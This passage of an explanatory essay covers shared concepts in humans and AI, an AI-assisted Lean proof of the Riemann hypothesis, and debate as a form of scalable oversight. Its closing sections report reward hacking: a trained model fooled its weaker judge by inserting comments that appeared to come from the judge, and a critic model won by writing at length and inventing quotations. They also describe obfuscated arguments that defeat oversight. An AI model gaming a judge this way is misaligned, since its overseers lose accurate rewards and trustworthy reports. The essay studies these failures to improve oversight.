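Some researchers expect minds that learn about the same world to form much the same concepts. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis". *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes it as the hypothesis that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they have different designs and learn from different kinds of data. A representation is the list of numbers that a network produces for an input, such as a photograph or a sentence.

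Researchers cannot compare these lists number by number, because one network may produce 1,000 numbers where another produces 4,000. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, Huh and colleagues instead measured whether models place the same items close together. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs with captions. For each photograph, a researcher finds the ten others that an image model represents most similarly. She then does the same for its caption with a language model, and counts how many of the ten items appear on both lists:

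score = average of (number of shared neighbours ÷ 10)

If four of the ten usually match, the score is 0.4. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that these scores rise as models improve.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that they no longer corresponded across models, and used the results to estimate the score each measure would give by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared from measures that compare the overall arrangement of all the items. Models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. For example, an image model and a language model might both place "cat" near "dog" but differ in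 where they place animals as a whole relative to furniture.

The correction is in dispute. Researchers often compare many layers of two networks and report the best match. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting this best score can remove the evidence of overall convergence, so they regard the question as open. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its supporters specify what counts as the same representation. Almost any two representations will match on a small enough set of items if researchers may freely stretch and rotate one to fit the other. But if all the distances have to be equal, representations from models of different sizes generally won't match.

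*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models converge with each other and with the human brain overwhelming, but acknowledges that nobody agrees on what they are converging to. Both sides can be right if the representations agree only on which items are close neighbours, meaning most similar to each other. That would be enough to produce many shared categories while leaving room for differences elsewhere.

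Even full convergence would not show that machines have only human concepts. The hypothesis is that models become more alike as they become more capable. Future machines may be more capable than people, and they could then agree with one another on concepts that no person has. And if today's models resemble people, this may be because they learned from text and photographs that people made.

AlphaZero is a better test here because it learned from its own games rather than human ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still predict many human chess concepts from the values of its units. This is good evidence that different learners can find the same ideas, at least under the same rules.

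*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results from a different chess network. The researchers could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers, but typically with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy in a late layer. This shows that human concepts become harder to find, but it doesn't show that the network has concepts people lack, so the paper goes further than its evidence when it calls the late layers "alien". A layer that is about to produce a move doesn't have to preserve every fact about the position, and it may contain the human concepts in a form that the researchers' methods miss.

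The researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a different reason to expect machines and people to share concepts. According to LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, the hypothesis is that only a little information about most systems matters far away from them, and that a wide variety of minds will learn to use roughly the same summaries of that information. A car tyre, for example, contains an enormous number of air molecules, but a driver only needs to know the pressure. A machine that predicted how cars behave would presumably need the concept of pressure too.

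Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of this for two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden quantities. They give conditions under which one agent's concept must be expressible in terms of the other's. Roughly, the concept must account for all the information that the parts of a system carry about one another, and it must be possible to work out the concept from any one of several parts. For example, once someone knows a coin's bias, the first hundred tosses don't help them predict the next hundred. Either hundred is also enough to estimate the bias. Another agent that predicted the tosses equally well would need a concept equivalent to the bias, even if it used a different name.

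The theorem explains why people and machines should share concepts like pressure. But it assumes that the agents already agree in their predictions, and a machine with superhuman knowledge could predict things that people can't. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that people could translate the concepts behind those predictions.

### Inventing words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines become more capable. They propose coining new words for the machine concepts that people find. If researchers find a unit that responds to cheerful or gloomy text and call it the "sentiment" unit, they will tend to assume that it matches the human idea of sentiment. A new word would remind them that it might not, and they could combine it with other words, as people combine "house" with "boat".

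Instead of coining new words for machine concepts, people could use longer descriptions made of existing words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that such a description may exist for any machine concept, but compare relying on it to having to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. This is a good case for new words, but it makes the concepts sound less alien, because a concept that can be described in English, even at great length, is not ineffable.

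A language model stores each word as a list of numbers. Their method adds a new word and adjusts only its numbers until requests containing it produce the desired kind of answer. In one trial, Gemma, a small Google model, scored its own answers, and they trained a new word to stand for whatever it scored highly. Answers to requests for something extremely "good" in this sense scored 3.8 out of 5 on average. Answers to requests for the opposite averaged 3.2, and the lowest-scoring ones were often refusals. So the word captured something about how the model scores answers, but the effect was small.

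In larger trials reported in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers. On average, using the new words closed 92 percent of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. The researchers also asked Gemma what the words meant. Replacing each word with a description based on Gemma's replies closed 83 percent of the gap, although nobody had trained the model to describe the words.

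Some of the replies were odd. For example, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word the researchers had trained to produce one-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to four. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people don't use it to mean "brief".

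People can learn this use of "lack" as soon as someone tells them about it. It shows that machines can associate words in unexpected ways, but a brief answer is an ordinary concept. The researchers had also chosen the seven concepts themselves, so they knew what each word was supposed to mean.

The team also trained a word for a less familiar concept, answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 percent when given examples instead. Anyone can understand the definition, but a person would probably find it hard to tell which of two answers fits it. This is a little like the tesseract, which mathematicians can describe but not picture.

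Neither team tested whether people could learn a machine's concept from a new word. They showed that a word can help control a model, but a user can do that without knowing what the word means. Richardson similarly argued that borrowed words might let people refer to something they cannot think about.

### Whether any machine concept is beyond learning

AlphaZero's concepts are the best evidence so far that a machine can form an idea that is new to people but that they can learn with effort. The study could not have found an idea that people can never learn, because the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker network could pick up. Many of the concepts they discarded were probably either already known or useful in just one position. Grandmasters did worse on two of the concepts, but this doesn't show that people can't learn them, because each involved only a few puzzles and limited study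 time. Pepperberg's work with a parrot showed that a different kind of teaching can greatly change what a mind appears able to learn.

Chess also limits how alien a concept can be. People can describe every position and every legal move, and each of AlphaZero's concepts is a finite list of weights, so anyone with the network and a computer could calculate how strongly a position displays a given concept. People are therefore not representationally closed to the concept, although they might be psychologically closed to it if no amount of study gave them a feel for what the positions that display it have in common.

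A concept in a language model could be harder to identify because it may correspond to something in the outside world. Researchers can calculate exactly when a feature of the model is active and still not know what it represents. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically alter a model's answer, and that nobody knows how to reason about why. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues cite research in which one model passed traits to another of the same family through text that seemed meaningless to people.

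These effects might come from concepts that people lack, or they might be accidents of training. A better candidate for such a concept would be a feature that helps a machine predict something about the world and that people still cannot understand after years of trying with good teaching and tools, though even then they might only need more time.

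## A proof that computers have checked and people do not yet understand

Machines have more room in mathematics than in chess to produce ideas that people cannot follow, but computers can check a mathematical proof that no one understands. The Riemann hypothesis is the best example so far. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI system, Claude, and made the proof public on 20 November 2026. By the next day, computers had checked every step. Two weeks later, mathematicians were still trying to work out why the theorem is true.

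### The theorem and the program that checks it

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number *s* greater than 1 is an endless sum:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and correspond to points on a plane. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other points lie on the line where the real part is ½. Their positions affect how the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, and the actual number is 78,498. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis puts the tightest possible limit on how far off such estimates can be.

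Lean, which dates from 2013, is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, starting from a few axioms. A textbook author can call a step obvious and move on, but in Lean the proof fails until someone justifies the step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes mathematicians who repair one error in a proof only to find more, and presents Lean as a remedy. Most Lean users build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

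Alpöge posted a four-page note and 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people had ever written. The files also prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis for the Dirichlet *L*-functions, a family of related functions.

There was no accompanying paper. Alpöge explained in his note that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and would be unreadable "slop". Three days later, he admitted that the figure was a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the draft is about 60,000 pages long. Alpöge added that most of it was probably unnecessary.

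### What people had to check themselves

Mathematicians usually take months to check an important proof, as Yates points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified this proof in a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They applied four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026).

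1. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code has to prove that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them and found a match.
4. The proof has to be valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, accepted it.

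Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. The communities also ran the checks on a passive copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. One of the independent checkers finished in 27 minutes and 42 seconds (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

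A person has to judge the first criterion, because a program cannot decide whether a formal statement expresses the intended claim. For the original hypothesis, people had done this before Alpöge's proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, so Alpöge could not word it to suit his proof.

The statements about Dirichlet *L*-functions came with the release, so people had to read them with more care. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines them clause by clause. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is greater than 0. Changing this to "at least 0" would make the statements false, because some of these functions have zeros whose real part is exactly 0. Lean would then accept no proof of them. A statement that was too weak would be a more dangerous mistake, because Lean would accept a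 proof of it. But twenty-odd lines are short enough for many experts to read closely, and they did not have to read the other 17 million.

A rival manuscript from the same week has the opposite problem, because people can read its argument but it doesn't prove the theorem. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician who had worked without AI, hurriedly posted a 940-page attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Masullo himself said it was far from ready. About ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed, and one crucial step that is equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

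### Shorter versions and the first explanations

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed the original proof on 21 November. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems, in a compact edition and a longer one meant for readers. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six checking programs, and all of them had accepted it by 26 November (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

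The table shows how long a person would take to read each version at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, seven days a week.

| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17 million | About 16 years |
| Readable edition, 25 November | 300,000 | About 104 days |
| Compact edition, 25 November | 76,000 | About 26 days |

Hardly anyone could follow new mathematics at ten seconds a line, so these times are the minimum needed just to look at the text. The readable edition is also about four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest version is not the easiest to understand. Still, in five days, a job that would have taken half a career became one that a determined specialist could attempt in a few months.

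Others tried to explain the argument in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November, written with three AI systems, and had expanded it to 265 pages by the next day. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits the size of a certain sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves in full. These gaps are only in the explanation, because the computer has checked the whole argument.

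McBurnett lists several more attempts from the following days. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that marks the steps it assumes. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map that links the argument to the code. The company Axiom extended the method to whole families of number systems, though its result still depends on three published theorems. Applying an idea to a new case is usually good evidence of understanding it, but the evidence is weaker here because AI systems did much of this work and may have made the extension without any person grasping the idea.

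On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

### What is still missing

McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying of the situation in late November, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". A proof can give people a reason to believe a theorem without explaining why it is true.

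A much simpler theorem shows the difference between checking a proof and understanding why the result is true. The first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. One proof shows that the rule holds for *n* = 1 and that adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, turns *n*² into (*n* + 1)². A student can check this proof and still wonder where the squares come from. Another proof arranges dots in a square. Each new odd number is the number of dots in the L-shaped border that turns one square into the next larger one, so the total has to be a square. Mathematicians have a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but they are still looking for an explanation of why it is true, like the one the dots give for odd numbers.

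The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a solution since 2000. In its statement of 4 December, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute treats the theorem as proved and calls Alpöge's announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", but it expects the road to a rigorous human understanding to be arduous. The institute wrote the prize rules when computer-checked proofs were much less developed, but it still considers their principles valid, and these concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It has not said who, if anyone, will get the money.

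The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object to the result more strongly. They argue that a proof has traditionally let a mathematician confirm a theorem without trusting anyone else, and has also given her ideas that she can grasp and share. Ordinary proofs leave out steps and contain small mistakes, but experts can check them because they understand them. A machine can check a formal proof, which includes every step, without anyone understanding it. De Toffoli and Duede think that the large number of formal proofs from AI may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

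The first of these jobs depends partly on the proof's length. Nobody will spend 16 years checking the original version, but a specialist might read the compact one in a few months. She would still have to trust thousands of Mathlib files and the many small steps that Lean's automatic commands fill in. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians already trust one another about work outside their own fields, so her trust in Lean and Mathlib would differ from ordinary practice only in degree.

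The lack of ideas that people can share is a better reason to be dissatisfied, but not a reason to doubt the theorem or avoid using it. In 1976, for example, the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that was certain to be right only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis held. The test is now certain to be right, whether or not anyone understands why. Calling the triumph "empty" overlooks this kind of use.

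The mathematician Terence Tao had anticipated the problem. In a lecture in July 2026, he warned that people might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the essay based on that lecture, divides the solution of a problem into five stages:

1. Someone finds a proof.
2. Someone verifies it.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
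4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. The result enters the standard theory of its field, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Machines have sped up the first two stages far more than the others. Tao expects proofs to pile up faster than people can absorb them, and wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving a result first and more for explaining it. The Riemann proof passed the second stage within a day and is now in the third.

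Tao also warns that AI-written guides may not be enough for people to understand the proof. Current systems often dwell on trivial points and hurry past the new ideas. Better writing could create a different problem by making every step look equally easy, so that readers don't know where to slow down. When a human author struggles with a step, the text usually shows it, perhaps through an unusually careful lemma or an apology. As a young man, Tao filled the margins of a difficult paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he credits the struggle with teaching him how Bourgain thought.

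He proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. It is fair to call such a proof incomplete, since people still have to work out how to explain it. The rule about publishing is harder to defend if it covers files on a website, because if Alpöge had kept his files private until he could lecture on them, Sernau's team could not have shortened the proof and Rubinstein could not have started explaining it.

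Mathematicians have gone through this process before without AI. In 1799, Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored the argument, which had a gap. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824. A few years later, Évariste Galois found a way to tell which equations have such a formula by studying the symmetries among their solutions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Abel's original proof is now largely forgotten, while Galois's approach became fundamental to algebra. Abel's proof was short, but the best explanation came later, from Galois. Sernau's team has so far produced only a shorter proof.

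### A result that people absorbed in days

People do not always struggle with proofs that machines find. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had relied on to argue that certain problems are hard.

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. Imagine *n* switches and a list of conditions that each mention three of them, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on". The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches satisfies every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. Faster methods existed, but their worst-case running time still grew by some fixed factor with each switch. The hypothesis was that every method must have this kind of growth, and the new algorithm disproves it by running faster than that even in the worst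 case.

Like the Riemann proof, the refutation came with a proof in Lean. But that same month, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. So a proof found by a machine need not be hard to understand.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Riemann proof. A single algorithm is enough to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so people only have to understand that algorithm and why it works. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many zeros, so no single example could prove it. The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, may be an intermediate case. AI-generated work on it appeared in September 2026, and in December the Clay Mathematics Institute said people were still developing their understanding of the new ideas.

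### What kind of limit this is

Claude and Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language that people designed. Mathlib is the only library the files build on directly, and the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Anyone can trace the definition of a new term in the proof back to terms that people had already defined. People can therefore represent the theorem and each step of the argument, so this is not a case of representational closure. In Vlerick and Boudry's table of predicaments, it is a case where people can state the truth but have not yet grasped what makes it true.

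Psychological closure would mean that people could never understand the proof, and two weeks of trying is not evidence of that. Early signs suggest that they could. Rubinstein's guide states its thirteen unproved hypotheses in classical number-theoretic terms, which would be hard if the argument relied on ideas foreign to the subject.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador compared the proof with others by automatically sorting their steps into fields of mathematics. He writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the argument that belongs to a new branch of the subject. In March 2026, Tao had said that such a problem would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing fields. In October he suggested that people and AI might make further progress around 2050. If Zador is right, this is another case of an expert mistaking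 a very hard problem for one that required new concepts.

Alpöge himself thinks that mathematicians lack the right concepts. According to McBurnett, he regards any real difficulty as a sign that they have set up the problem badly, and the long proof could help them find better definitions. This is compatible with Zador's view, since a proof can work without the concepts that would make it easy to understand. Ruffini also lacked a theory of symmetries like Galois's. But students can learn Galois's concepts, and nothing suggests that the concepts missing here would be different.

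The proof is not evidence against ineffable facts, because Claude wrote it in Lean, which cannot express a truth that people are unable to state. The proof also may not record how Claude found the argument. Tao complains that AI systems reveal little about how they solve problems, whereas human authors can describe their false starts. Claude may have relied on a pattern for which people have no concept, much as AlphaZero's choice of moves can depend on a pattern that its examples do not make obvious. Zador suspects something less mysterious and compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching much further ahead than a person can. In that case, people may lack only time and memory. To find out, researchers would have to study the model as well as the proof.

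It is also possible that the Riemann hypothesis has no short explanation. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof needed a computer to check nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. Twenty years later, other mathematicians had cut the number to 633 but still used a computer. Mathematicians understand why checking these arrangements settles the question, even if nobody can keep all the cases in mind. They might eventually understand the Riemann proof in the same way, by learning its plan and leaving the details to machines.

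## How people can check reasoning they cannot follow

People did not have to understand the Riemann proof to learn that it was correct, because a small program could check every step. Most of what people want from AI systems doesn't come with such a proof. A company that asks for a safe drug, or for a large program without security holes, may get an answer that nobody there can assess. An overseer is the person or weaker system responsible for judging and correcting an AI system. Methods meant to help an overseer judge work it could not have done or fully followed are usually called "scalable oversight". Each method depends on what the overseer can verify.

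### Finding an answer and checking it

In the 3-SAT puzzle from the previous section, anyone can check a given setting of the switches against each condition. Finding a setting that satisfies them all can take far longer. Roughly, computer scientists use "P" for the problems that a program can solve quickly and "NP" for those whose answers a program can check quickly. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square. Most computer scientists expect that NP contains problems that P does not, but nobody has proved it.

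*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applies this distinction to training AI. People can teach a system to label photographs by labelling some themselves. They can also train it to do things they cannot do, as long as they can recognise success. Most people cannot do a backflip, for example, but can see whether a robot has done one. For some tasks, however, a mistake may be too subtle for people to notice. Another system could point it out, but people might not be able to tell whether that criticism was right without a further criticism of it.

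However much computing power it has, a checker can confirm only that a stated claim follows. As with the Riemann proof, people still have to judge whether it is the claim they meant. That judgment is harder for a drug, because nobody can write down exactly what "safe" means. Similarly, a program can pass every test its owner wrote and still fail at its job because the owner forgot to test for something.

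### Checking a difference that the judge cannot see

A judge can sometimes test a claim without having the concepts behind it. In a well-known example, a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If she cannot tell the balls apart, she has a 1 in 2 chance of being right each time, and a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of being right 20 times in a row. So if she keeps answering correctly, the man can become almost certain that the balls differ without knowing what red looks like.

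Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the idea to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The person accepts the answer only if it passes a series of checks, each of which has a limited chance of passing a false answer. If that chance is at most one half, whatever happened in the other checks, a false answer has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing ten checks.

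The colour-blind man has verified that his friend can tell the balls apart, but not that they differ in colour. They could be the same colour, and she could be telling them apart by a tiny scratch.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems should argue in front of a human judge.

1. Both systems see a question and state their answers.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
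3. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so neither gains by covering for the other.

The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, each system should learn to be honest because the other would expose its lies.

In their example, two AI systems debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A complete comparison would include arguments for and against each place on beaches, weather and much else. The debate follows a single path through these arguments because each system picks the point most worth disputing. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching one game of Go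 between two professionals. An amateur who cannot evaluate the moves still learns something about which player is better from who wins.

To see how much work this can save, suppose Alice claims that exactly 82,026 of the numbers from 1 to 1,048,576 (2²⁰) are prime, when the true total is 82,025. Her claim depends on about a million smaller claims, each that a particular number is or isn't prime.

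1. Alice has to state how many primes there are in each half of the range. The true counts are 43,390 and 38,635. Hers must add up to 82,026, so at least one of them is wrong.
2. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way.
3. They continue until the range contains only one number. This takes 20 rounds, because each round halves the range.
4. Alice has now made a false claim about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

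The judge does 20 additions and tests one number out of a million. If Alice had given the true total, she could have given true counts in every round, leaving Bob no false count to pick.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little a judge needs to read. In one of its protocols, Alice writes down the result of each step in a calculation, and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. If there are 2²⁰ simple logical steps (more than a million), the judge needs 23 binary digits: 20 to identify the step, one for its result and two for its inputs.

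### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any question in the class PSPACE, even if the judge can do only polynomial-time calculations. PSPACE contains the questions a computer could answer, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. One example is which player would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both played perfectly. A judge who checks one system's answer without hearing an opponent can settle only questions in NP.

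The proof treats a debate as a game. Alice can win if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement such that, whatever he replies to that, and so on, the judge ends up agreeing with her. In symbols, with *H* for the judge's verdict on question *q*:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … *H*(*q*, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Every question in PSPACE can take this form.

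The theorem assumes that both systems argue perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies a fixed rule without error. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with people.

Unlimited computing power matters because a truthful system may need far more of it than a liar does. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest system needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. However, the systems must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

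### False arguments without a visible flaw

Bob wins the argument about primes because he can tell which count is wrong. But a dishonest system could divide its claim into parts so that nobody can tell which part is false. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime. Both systems can quickly test the number and see that it isn't, but the test does not reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but to find it Bob would have to find a factor, and that may be too hard for either system. If he picks a range at random, Alice will almost certainly be right about it, and he will lose.

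In this case, Bob could ask the judge to run the quick test. But a system may often have good reason to think an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Barnes and Christiano identified this "obfuscated arguments" problem in 2020. Debaters who defended wrong answers could make long, complicated arguments that their opponents could not answer briefly.

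Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose changing what each side has to do.

1. Alice, the "prover", divides her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the "estimator", gives the probability that each of them is true. He does not have to find a false one.
3. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
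4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice now has to find the flaw. In the example, Bob could say that each range has a very small chance of containing a factor. Those small chances add up to serious doubt about the whole claim, and Alice cannot show that any of his numbers is unreasonable because she doesn't know where the factor is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover.

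But if the number were prime, Bob's doubts would still undermine Alice's argument, and each would be too small for her to dispute. The guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore covers only "stable" arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of their parts. A programmer could make a stable argument that code works by running many overlapping tests, so that the conclusion would probably hold even if some tests were poor evidence. The method rejects correct arguments that are unstable, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones. This is safer than accepting false arguments, but people would sometimes reject the truth. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability because the original had caused an error in the main theorem.

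### What the judge has to understand

Irving and colleagues ask whether a person could judge a debate about a proof that is thousands of pages long and uses unfamiliar mathematics. In their example from category theory, an abstract branch of algebra, two AI systems agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that there is only one forgetful functor, and that a functor has only one left adjoint. One of the systems, Alice, then denies that there is only one free functor. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that she is wrong, because the conclusion follows from the form of the sentences.

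This works if the systems can reduce their dispute to a mechanical step. But people often reason with concepts they cannot turn into rules, such as the fairness of a contract. Irving and colleagues accept that a system's argument might depend on a concept of this kind that the judge lacks. The system would then have to convince the judge that the concept was sound, which might be impossible.

Debate could therefore help with psychological closure, because a judge can check an argument one step at a time without grasping the whole. It helps much less with representational closure, because a debate can never reach a decisive claim that people cannot state. At best, the systems could argue about consequences that people can observe, just as the colour-blind man tested his friend's answers without seeing the colours.

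### Experiments with weaker AI judges

In the first experiment, in 2018, a small neural network judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Irving and colleagues then had two programs argue for different digits by taking turns to reveal three pixels each. The program arguing for the correct digit won 88.9 percent of the time. But the programs could not misreport a pixel, so they could mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show.

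Experiments with debates in natural language have had mixed results. Researchers reported in 2022 that short debates about a story did not help judges, but another team found in 2023 that longer debates did. The second team's judges could ask questions but could not read the story, so some of the benefit may have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge had not seen.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) withheld nothing from the judge. One model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle and defended its solution. A critic model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five combinations of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when it heard only the first model, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no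 difference.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but the second condition makes sense, because a judge who doesn't check the objections has to decide whom to trust, which debate was supposed to avoid.

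These models had not trained for debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the model simply wrote solutions and the judge rewarded those it rated correct, the rewards kept rising while the answers got worse. The model had learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge. By 60 percent of the way through training, it did this in almost every solution.

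Kenton and colleagues then trained the model to also play a critic that won when the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded it for correct answers. More importantly, its accuracy did not fall afterwards. In most real uses nobody has the correct answers, so nobody would know to stop training before accuracy fell.

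The critic also learned to exploit the judge. It won almost every debate by writing at great length until the researchers imposed limits of up to 150 words. Such limits can also keep an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations, and a further reply from the first model helped to compensate. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from such replies, so their value may depend on the judge or on training.

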